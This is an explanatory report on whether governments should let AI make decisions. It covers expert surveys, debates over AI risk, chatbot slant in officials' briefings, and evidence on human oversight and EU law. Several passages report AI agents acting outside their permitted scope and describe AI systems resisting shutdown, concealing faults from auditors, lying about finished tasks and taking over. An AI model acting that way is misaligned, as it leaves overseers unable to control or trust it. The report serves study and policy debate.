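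The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents had chosen to work on these risks, so they were probably more worried than most researchers. It covered catastrophe, not whether governments should delegate decisions, although misuse could include a dictatorship using AI to crush dissent. Even these specialists disagreed about what would go wrong, which makes it harder to protect a government system by guarding against a single scenario.

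There is now some evidence from real systems. In 2026, leading AI developers disclosed several cases in which their own agents had acted outside their permitted scope, including the attack on Hugging Face. These incidents show that telling a capable agent its limits does not ensure that it will respect them, and that even its makers, who know more about it than any customer could, may find out only afterwards. A ministry that bought a similar agent would usually have fewer specialists to notice the problem.

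The incidents don't show that the agents had been pretending to be reliable while they waited for more power. Many happened during testing or training, sometimes on tasks that involved hacking, and the agents had tools that a system for sorting benefit claims wouldn't need. The disclosures also don't show how often agents stay within their limits. They are most relevant to plans like the UAE's, if agents there will choose their own steps and use other government software. They have little relevance to a fixed rule like New Zealand's.

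### What officials read before they decide

AI can also influence a government while officials keep all the formal authority, because officials now ask chatbots to summarise subjects or suggest policies. Marsh (2026) examines this in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* for AlgorithmWatch, which studies how automated systems affect society. His main concern is that a summary can be accurate but skewed by which facts it includes and which views it presents as a consensus. An official who checks the facts will find nothing wrong.

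Marsh and his co-author Michele Loi tested prompts like those they expected officials to write. In one test, a policy analyst asked for help answering emails from two German politicians' offices about AI regulation. Both emails asked for an evidence-based answer. The model wrote that the evidence favoured strong regulation in its reply to the centre-left office, but that it favoured caution about sweeping rules in its reply to the centre-right office. Both replies gave the level of confidence as medium.

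The two emails also expressed opposite views, and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so this example can't show that the politician's name alone changed the answer. But AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* says that changing a detail such as a minister's name did reverse the answer in some cases. Some guidance advises officials to tell the chatbot whom they are briefing. Whatever changed the answer here, an official who follows that advice may get the minister's own opinion back, presented as evidence.

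Another test used an argument for nuclear power and changed only its source. The model rated the argument at 0.78 out of 1 when it came from an economics institute at a Swiss university, and at 0.58 when it came from the Swiss Energy Foundation, which normally opposes nuclear power. The model treated it as implausible that the foundation would make this argument. Many people would instead rate the argument higher when it came from the foundation, since an argument that persuades a longstanding opponent may be unusually strong.

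The tests were small, and Marsh notes that the effects didn't always appear and that the chatbot sometimes recognised what was happening. The tests can't show how often chatbots mislead real officials. It is also hard to find out what officials ask chatbots. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often uses a chatbot for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. The British government released seven questions that its technology secretary had put to ChatGPT, then rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

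Officials have always relied on advisers and lobbyists with opinions of their own, as Marsh acknowledges, but these people usually have rivals who argue the other side. If officials in many departments ask a few chatbots similar questions, the same slant could appear in all their briefings and look like independent agreement. An official can reduce the risk by asking the question in several ways, as German federal guidelines recommend. Finding a slant that all the briefings share would require comparing how departments use chatbots, but most of the guidance Marsh reviewed asks for human oversight without specifying what it involves. Requiring a person to approve each decision doesn't help, because a person is already making the decision.

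## What divides the experts?

Experts who favour AI in government and experts who fear it have often read the same research, so more evidence alone may not bring them to agree. In a few studies, researchers have tried to find out what divides them. The studies covered advanced AI or AI in general, and none covered whether software should decide benefit claims or tenders. But several of the disputed points, such as whether people can always switch a system off, also matter to government ministries.

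### Tool or agent?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity.) About two thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry, and 9% (about ten people) were AI safety researchers. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

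The experts' answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

| Statement (average rating, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
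|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

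The three groups disagreed most about whether people could switch off an AI system and whether people exaggerate the risks. They were close together on self-preservation drives, which might lead a system to resist being switched off. The academics and industry researchers weren't confident about the off switch either, since both groups' averages were slightly below the midpoint.

The clusters are tendencies, and many people don't fit neatly into one. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

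A public agency may also depend on an AI system that it is able to switch off. One respondent may have considered whether people could cut the power to a system, and another whether an office could still do its work afterwards. The statement doesn't distinguish between these questions.

### Does ignorance explain the lack of concern?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from safety research. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

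Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. This is possible, but the survey can't show it, because people's views may come first. Those who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers, while those who find the subject implausible won't spend time learning its vocabulary.

A person's job could also explain both their familiarity with safety terms and their concern about AI. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in AI safety, which teaches these terms and attracts people who are already concerned. Including them could create a link across the whole sample even if knowing the terms made no difference to anyone else. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at -0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5%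 of the variation in that belief.

The same reasoning could be used against the people who worry. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine-learning methods, so a sceptic could say they are afraid because they don't know how the systems work. Anyone who rejects this explanation should be equally cautious about the first one.

One part of the survey did test cause and effect. Field randomly gave each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that reading a few pages won't move many experts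 from one cluster to the other.

### High risks and high benefits

Many of the AI scientists whom Bao and colleagues surveyed belong to neither of the two camps that the two clusters of belief might suggest. The researchers sorted them with latent profile analysis, which groups people whose answers follow a similar pattern. This produced five groups, which O'Donovan and colleagues report alongside a comparison with the public.

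| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists already accepts both sides' main claims, that AI could do great good and great harm. Hearing about another successful trial or another failure may not change their minds much. They still have to decide which benefits justify which risks, and in which uses, and a profile of their general attitudes to AI doesn't show how they would decide.

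### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagreed only because they hadn't heard the other side, a long, careful discussion should bring them closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to test this through adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. The project followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI specialists gave a much higher chance of human extinction from AI than generalist forecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other.

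The new project ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people, eleven sceptics and eleven "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events, usually within a year or two, and the other two were specialists. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Many of them had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

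The participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The two groups argued about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition leaves out a future in which people live comfortably under machines that they can't remove from power, so the forecasts don't measure the danger of giving AI authority.

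| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
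| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The forecasts changed only slightly, and little of that change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered theirs.

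Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. This result isn't unusual for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

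### Which disputed points explained the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their view of the long-term risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would be worried by such a finding, since they gave little weight to theory but said they would respond to a real demonstration. If there was no such finding, the concerned group would be reassured that several more years had passed without these abilities appearing.

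But even answering this question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples that show why a single answer changes so little. A sceptic starts with an estimate of 1% and considers a question with a 20% chance of the more worrying answer. That answer raises the estimate to about 3.4%, and the other lowers it to about 0.4%. A concerned participant starts at 25% and considers a different question, with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, which is still higher than the sceptic's estimate after the more worrying answer.

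People constantly discuss near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, but these turned out to be weak cruxes. Both groups already expected very capable AI this century, so a better model confirmed what each believed. In 2026 AI developers disclosed that their own agents had acted outside their permitted scope. That is closer to what the sceptics asked to see, but it is still less than an AI copying itself and resisting shutdown.

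Longer-term expectations explained more of the gap. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant area, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their estimates of very bad outcomes were much closer for the next thousand years than for this century.

The question about AI displacing humans is the most relevant to government. Someone who expects displacement in 2450 can treat automating a tax office as an administrative reform that later generations could reverse, while someone who expects it in 2045 may see each new system as a step in a transfer of power that today's young officials will live through. But the question leaves unclear whether people who freely follow AI advice that serves their interests count as displaced, and some participants might not have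 considered displacement bad.

These forecasts rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, including humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Each group also said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. This is reasonable if people trust their peers to notice important evidence, but a group can then keep the same view because each member is waiting for the others to change theirs.

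Experts who estimate different probabilities don't always recommend different policies. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. A government could therefore get similar advice about precautions from people whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Normal technology and AI 2027

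Two well-known publications from 2025 show a similar difference in assumptions. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI companies use their own systems to speed up AI research and soon build systems far more capable than any human. AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quoting it at length.

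**Speed.** In slides on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from its development into products and its spread through society, and stresses the large gap between models and useful products. He and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety concerns are a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use.

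AI Futures Project replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospitals, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. AI Futures Project argues that hours are a poor measure of influence, since an official could ask a chatbot for a tariff policy in a single session.

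Both sides can be right about government, because a legislature or court may take years to let a system make decisions while its staff start asking chatbots for advice the day they become available. The evidence about old statistical tools is a better guide to formal delegation, and the evidence about doctors to the informal influence that Marsh describes. New Zealand is an exception to the slow pattern because its Parliament authorised automated decisions under urgency, though the planned system is very simple.

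The larger disagreement is about how fast AI will improve inside AI companies. AI Futures Project expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, and they think AI will learn slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars needed two decades of careful trials, while a program learned chess in hours by playing against itself. AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in months, so future systems might also learn from much less experience. In government, mistakes would harm people, so a system can't learn which benefit rule works best by trying thousands of rules on claimants. But it might learn a lot from records of rules governments have already tried.

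**Autonomy.** Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can stay in control of AI without approving every decision. Auditors can check a system before and during its use, monitors can call in a person when it behaves unexpectedly, and engineers can give it access only to what it needs. For example, a benefits system with no access to police records can't misuse them. AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts they would hold against a much more capable system. It draws an analogy with the CIA, which needs good computer security but also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy. On this view, a government would need to know what a very capable system is trying to do, as well as limit what it can access.

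**Limits on AI's power.** Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is an incoherent idea, according to an outline of *AI as Normal Technology*. They would rather ask about a system's power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They also argue that chance limits what any intelligence can achieve. For example, they think trained people already forecast elections with close to the best possible accuracy. AI Futures Project accepts that a limit exists but sees no reason to place it at the level of today's best humans, because better methods and tools have repeatedly raised that level.

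Both the benefits and the dangers of AI in government depend partly on whether better reasoning can greatly improve the results of policy. If the results of economic policy depend mostly on chance, even a brilliant system would govern only slightly better than a good finance ministry, and there is little reason to give it authority over policy. If better reasoning could greatly improve the results, refusing to use the system would mean giving up larger benefits, but a system with the wrong aims could also do more damage.

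Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the risk is zero. They recommend reducing this uncertainty and making society more resilient. AI Futures Project compares their position to that of people in early 2020 who thought it too speculative to prepare for a pandemic because the new coronavirus might not spread outside China. The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration had a similar disagreement about how far to trust an argument about something that hasn't happened yet.

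*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to the essay, says that rival worldviews can each "seem tautological to those who subscribe to them". This would help explain why eight weeks of argument changed so few people's minds. The worldviews are not necessarily equally good, since some of their predictions can be tested. The two teams have also managed to agree on several recommendations.

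Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the terms of this debate. In an essay excerpted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they criticise writers who treat human-level AI as a magic substance that will dissolve human institutions and leave only pure progress.

### A worked comparison of errors

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about arguments over AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A similar sorting helps with debates about AI in government, where people often argue about facts when their disagreement is about values, or use one word for two different arrangements.

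A hypothetical benefits agency makes a million decisions a year. Its officials get 6% of them wrong, and appeals correct half of those errors. A new system gets 2% wrong, but people find its decisions harder to challenge, so appeals correct only a tenth of its errors.

| | Officials | System |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Corrected on appeal | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| Lasting errors | 30,000 | 18,000 |

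The system leaves 12,000 fewer lasting errors than the officials, a smaller advantage than its accuracy suggests. Suppose it could also have a hidden fault that would add 50,000 uncorrected errors in the year it occurred. If *p* is the yearly chance of this fault, the system would leave an average of 18,000 + 50,000*p* lasting errors a year. This is more than the officials' 30,000 when *p* is above 24%.

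#### How likely is the fault?

Two experts who agree on everything else could still disagree about the system because one puts the chance of a fault at 5% and the other at 40%. If the system applies a fixed rule about deadlines, engineers could narrow this factual dispute by testing the software and studying the records of similar systems. An AI agent that chooses its own steps has few comparable cases, so an expert's estimate will depend more on whether they expect audits to find a fault or the agent to conceal it.

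CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends assessing the strength of the evidence that a risk will occur separately from the strength of the evidence that it won't. Suppose the evidence for a fault supports a chance of at least 10%, and the evidence against it rules out anything above 40%. The threshold of 24% lies between them, so the agency doesn't yet know which option is better. A single estimate of 20% would have hidden this uncertainty and made the system look like the better option.

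Other facts can matter as much as the chance of a fault. If appeals corrected half of the system's ordinary errors, the threshold would rise to 40%. If the fault added 50,000 errors a year for five years before anyone noticed, about as long as Robodebt's errors continued, the threshold for the chance of a new fault would fall to about 5%. Officials can also all make the same mistake at once, for example by misreading a new law. A 10% yearly chance of their adding 50,000 lasting errors this way would raise their average to 35,000 and the system's threshold to 34%.

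#### Which errors are worse?

Suppose everyone agrees that the fault is unlikely enough to ignore. The officials' 30,000 lasting errors are scattered across all kinds of claimants, while the system's 18,000 fall almost entirely on people with irregular incomes. Someone who counts every error equally will choose the system. Someone who thinks an error is twice as bad when it falls on a group that keeps being singled out will count the system's errors as 36,000 and choose the officials. The two options are equal when such an error counts for about 1.67 times as much as a scattered one.

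More data on error rates won't settle what that number should be. One reason to make it high is that the same people may lose their benefit, then their housing support, and then their trust that anyone will listen. But a person who loses a month's rent is no better off if the mistake was random, and a pattern of errors may be easier to notice and repair than 30,000 unrelated ones. Mullainathan's argument that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people supports a lower number, provided somebody looks for the pattern.

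People also differ over how much to fear a bad year. With a 10% chance of the fault, the system would average 23,000 lasting errors a year, well below the officials' 30,000, but in about one year out of ten it would make 68,000. An agency that wants the fewest errors over a decade should choose the system, while one that mainly wants to avoid a disaster might keep its officials. Danaher would add that neither total measures whether claimants received reasons they could understand.

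#### What counts as delegation?

The calculation so far assumes that the system's decisions take effect without approval. An expert who hears that the agency is "delegating to AI" may instead imagine an official checking each decision first. If this official caught half of the errors, including half of those from the hidden fault, the system would leave 9,000 ordinary lasting errors, the fault would add 25,000, and the threshold would rise from 24% to 84%.

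An expert who puts the chance of a fault at 40% would therefore oppose the first arrangement and could support the second. But if the official simply approves whatever the system proposes, the threshold is 24% again. If a survey asked only whether AI should be "involved in" benefit decisions, this expert might answer yes while a colleague with the same beliefs answered no, because they pictured different arrangements.

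## On what terms would experts let AI decide?

In November 2025, people from both sides of the argument over *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed that current AI systems "should not be allowed to have autonomous control over critical systems". They listed data centres, nuclear weapons, tech companies and government decision-making as extreme cases. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three members of the AI 2027 team (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen) and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher.

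The statement grew out of a two-day workshop that CSET hosted in July 2025. Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen went there to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted the statement from his conversations with the others, who rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. It is good evidence of what these six people accept, but it doesn't show how many other experts would sign it.

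The statement also leaves unclear which decisions it covers. The heading of this point is broader than the text below it and rules out AI making "important decisions", which the authors don't define. Suspending someone's benefit could count as important or as routine. The authors call control of government decision-making an extreme case, so they were probably thinking of AI running much of a government, not of software that handles one type of claim. They also think it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy.

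They give two reasons for caution. The first is that nobody has solved misalignment and tests often miss it, so they want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. The second is that AI systems may remain unreliable at simple tasks. None of the authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, a system asked to book a flight to Paris sometimes failed and then lied that it had succeeded.

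In a footnote, the AI 2027 team adds that handing important decisions to AI may one day make sense, but only after someone has "rigorously shown" that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled, meaning that they can't do serious harm even if misaligned. The team thinks we are not close to being able to show either. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not part of the footnote, describe AI in *AI as Normal Technology* as a tool that we "can and should remain in control of". The two teams might therefore disagree about whether to give authority to a system even if someone proved it trustworthy.

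None of the six appears to have withdrawn support since. In March 2026 Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, published *Types of Handoff to AIs*, which distinguishes two events. In a "trust handoff", AI systems become capable and powerful enough that they could plausibly take over the world if they tried. In a "decision handoff", they in effect make the most important decisions about society. He defines both without recommending either. The distinction shows a weakness in relying on human approval, because AI systems could gain the power to take over while people still made all the official decisions.

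According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo's group has also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which gives recommendations for delaying superintelligence. A delay would allow more time to develop the proof requested in the footnote. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they are expanding their essay into a book for 2027.

### Does human approval work?

The most common condition for letting AI into government is that a person must approve its decisions. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this often fails. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise officials' discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

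An agency can get around the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign each one. Giving that person real discretion has problems too. People sometimes defer to the system, as when London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. They also sometimes reject good advice. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

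Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An official overturns 60 recommendations, but only 20 of those were wrong. The official corrects 20 errors and adds 40, which leaves 70 wrong decisions instead of 50. If all errors are equally bad, review helps only when more than half of the official's changes are right.

In documents that call for "meaningful" oversight, the term usually means that officials can overrule the system, understand it, and consider all the other information. Green finds little evidence that this is enough. In some studies, explanations made people trust a system more even when it was wrong, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. He thinks the task itself is part of the problem. An agency buys a system because it predicts better than its staff, then asks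 the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

Green's other objection is that if a person is officially in charge of each decision, the leaders who chose a bad system can blame that person when it fails. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

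Some of the evidence is less clear than it looks. In a 2019 experiment by Green and a colleague, people assessed defendants with or without a risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score did not make their decisions more accurate and sometimes increased racial disparities. Green's own summary of this and similar research is milder, saying that algorithmic advice can make people more accurate, but that they are usually wrong about when to depart from it.

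There is also evidence that people can catch errors. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the British public sector, one participant told of a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary described something completely different. If she hadn't read the summary, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan. She could notice the error because she knew the case, and an official who sees only the system's output would lack that knowledge.

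Better design may also help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that both the interface and how an organisation designs the reviewer's job can support effective oversight. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, and mentions asking people for their own answer before they see the system's. The West Point cadets, who showed little automation bias, also answered first, though nobody tested whether that was the reason.

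*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer. In the example above, suppose the agency sends staff only the 100 cases in which the system is least confident, and these contain 15 of the 50 errors. Even a reviewer who caught every error in those cases would leave the other 35 in place.

A supporter of automation could argue from Green's evidence that if officials' changes usually make decisions worse, perhaps agencies should stop officials from making them. Green rejects this because many government algorithms are inaccurate or biased, and because some decisions need judgement about a person's circumstances. The first reason is weaker when a system clearly outperforms officials, so Green's objection then depends on how much that judgement matters.

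Green wants to move the main check earlier, before an agency uses an algorithm in a high-stakes decision. The agency would have to explain in writing why the task suits an algorithm and give evidence that any human review works. The public could then examine the explanation, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This puts responsibility on the leaders who choose the system. But a public review can also become a formality, and it happens before anyone knows how the system will behave in daily use.

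### Appeals and taking the decision back

Contestability deals with errors after they happen. Twelve of the policies Green examined let people ask for a human to review an automated decision. But the person affected has to notice the mistake, know about this right and have time to use it. People who have just lost their income are often the least able to do that, as the care cases in Idaho showed.

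An appeal works better if the person is told the reasons for the decision and keeps receiving payments until the appeal is settled. Continued payments cost the government money when the original decision was right, so it has to decide how much it will spend this way to avoid cutting off people who were entitled to payments.

Reversibility means the government can stop using a system and return the work to people. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a reply to Kokotajlo's post, argues that AI systems might one day hand decisions back to humans, and that this is likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their own institutions in the meantime. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to a benefits office. If it keeps some trained caseworkers and gives them real cases each month, it can switch the software off without leaving claimants unpaid. But keeping them reduces the savings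 that probably persuaded the government to automate, so their jobs are an obvious thing to cut when budgets are tight.

Switching off a system also doesn't undo what it has done. An agency can repay a wrongly suspended benefit, but it can't as easily reverse an eviction that followed.

### Testing, limits and openness

Under the joint statement's proposal, independent auditors would regularly evaluate the most advanced AI systems during and after training. An audit's value to a public agency depends on what the auditors measure. Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). A system that is right in 95% of cases could still give the same claimant different answers on different days.

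Auditors also need correct answers to compare with the system's. *Beyond accuracy* counted an output as correct if it matched the label a person had given, and acknowledges that some of those labels may be wrong. A welfare agency that tests new software against its old decisions has the same problem, because the software will score well if it repeats the officials' mistakes. The paper adds that a public body may be responsible both for justifying a system and for scrutinising it. An outside auditor avoids this conflict only if the agency can't choose which results to publish.

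Limiting what an AI system may decide reduces the damage that undetected faults can do. For example, an agency might let a system continue benefits but not refuse them. Some experts would let AI decide much less. One participant in *Fault Lines* said AI should not currently be used for any decisions that affect benefit payments or claims. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch urge officials to ask whether to use AI at all before asking how.

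Limits tend to weaken over time. Once a system is running well, adding another type of claim looks easy and safe, and each extension may seem too small to need a new debate. New Zealand's law makes such extensions easier because it grants much broader power than the ministry has planned to use.

Disclosure lets outsiders check whether an agency keeps to the other conditions. Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines the entry for Avola, a tool that supports caseworkers. According to the register, Avola makes no decisions automatically and caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may see the tool as simply applying the law, and their managers may expect them to follow it. A register would be more informative if it also included how often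 staff disagree with the tool and how many decisions made with it change on appeal.

Experts with different politics support such conditions. Sill, who writes for a free-market think tank and favours AI for routine work, also wants clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability, including for systems that agencies buy from companies.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them, as quoted in Statewatch's *Annex I*. According to *Recital 58*, these systems are high-risk because people who rely on benefits are in a vulnerable position and a decision can affect their livelihood and rights. The recital also says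 the law should not hamper innovation in public administration, so the Act regulates these systems without banning them.

The definition depends on what a system is for. Under European Commission guidance, it excludes a tool that suggests suitable services from anonymised data and pre-fills the applications, and one that only chooses which official should assess a claim. Both could still affect people. For example, someone may never apply for a benefit if the first tool doesn't suggest it.

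Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*), requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them with a button or similar procedure. The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Green's evidence suggests that awareness won't be enough, because the bias persists even after training.

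Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. For benefits, the closest thing to a requirement for human approval is the EU data protection law's restriction on solely automated decisions.

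The stop procedure must bring the system to a halt in "a safe state". A safe state is easy to picture for a factory machine, but a benefits agency would have to decide in advance whether payments continue when the software stops.

The EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because the technical standards and national enforcement authorities were not ready, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

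| Type of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas, including public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Under the rule in the last row, a benefits system that an agency introduces in November 2027 won't have to meet these requirements until August 2030, unless the agency significantly changes its design. Data protection law still applies in the meantime.

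Canada's federal government bases the need for human approval more directly on a decision's likely impact. Under the 2021 wording of its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which Green quotes, decisions likely to have a "high" or "very high" impact must include specific points at which a person can intervene, and "the final decision must be made by a human". Lower-impact decisions can be more automated.

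The Canadian approach answers the objection that a scale of delegation ignores what is at stake, but it depends on agencies rating impact accurately. An agency that judged impact as leniently as New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development judged its own bill could avoid the requirement for a human decision. The rule also doesn't fix the weaknesses in officials' review that Green's evidence suggests.

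### A benefit renewal and a national budget

Two hypothetical proposals show how the conditions work together. In the first, software renews a disability benefit when the claimant confirms that nothing has changed and the agency's records agree. It sends every other case to an official, so it can never refuse or reduce a payment. In the second, an AI system divides next year's national budget among health, defence, pensions and everything else. Neither decision needs a person's approval before it takes effect.

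| Condition | Benefit renewal | National budget |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval, if the government added it | An official can check a file | Ministers can't check every trade-off |
| Contestability | Staff can reopen a case | No individual appeal, and elections may be years away |
| Reversibility | Trained staff can take over | A closed hospital is hard to reopen |
| Independent testing | Thousands of past cases | One budget a year, with no agreed right answer |
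| Limits on scope | Can only continue a payment | Affects every public service |
| Public disclosure | The agency can publish the rule and its error rate | Publishing the reasons doesn't settle the priorities |

The difference is clearest in testing. If auditors check 10,000 past renewals and find that the software would have got 100 wrong, they can estimate its error rate at about 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points, as long as future cases are similar. Fifty years of budgets would give them only 50 cases, and they couldn't mark those right or wrong, because voters may disagree about whether a country spent too much or too little on defence. Green similarly argues that public policy in general often has ambiguous or conflicting goals.

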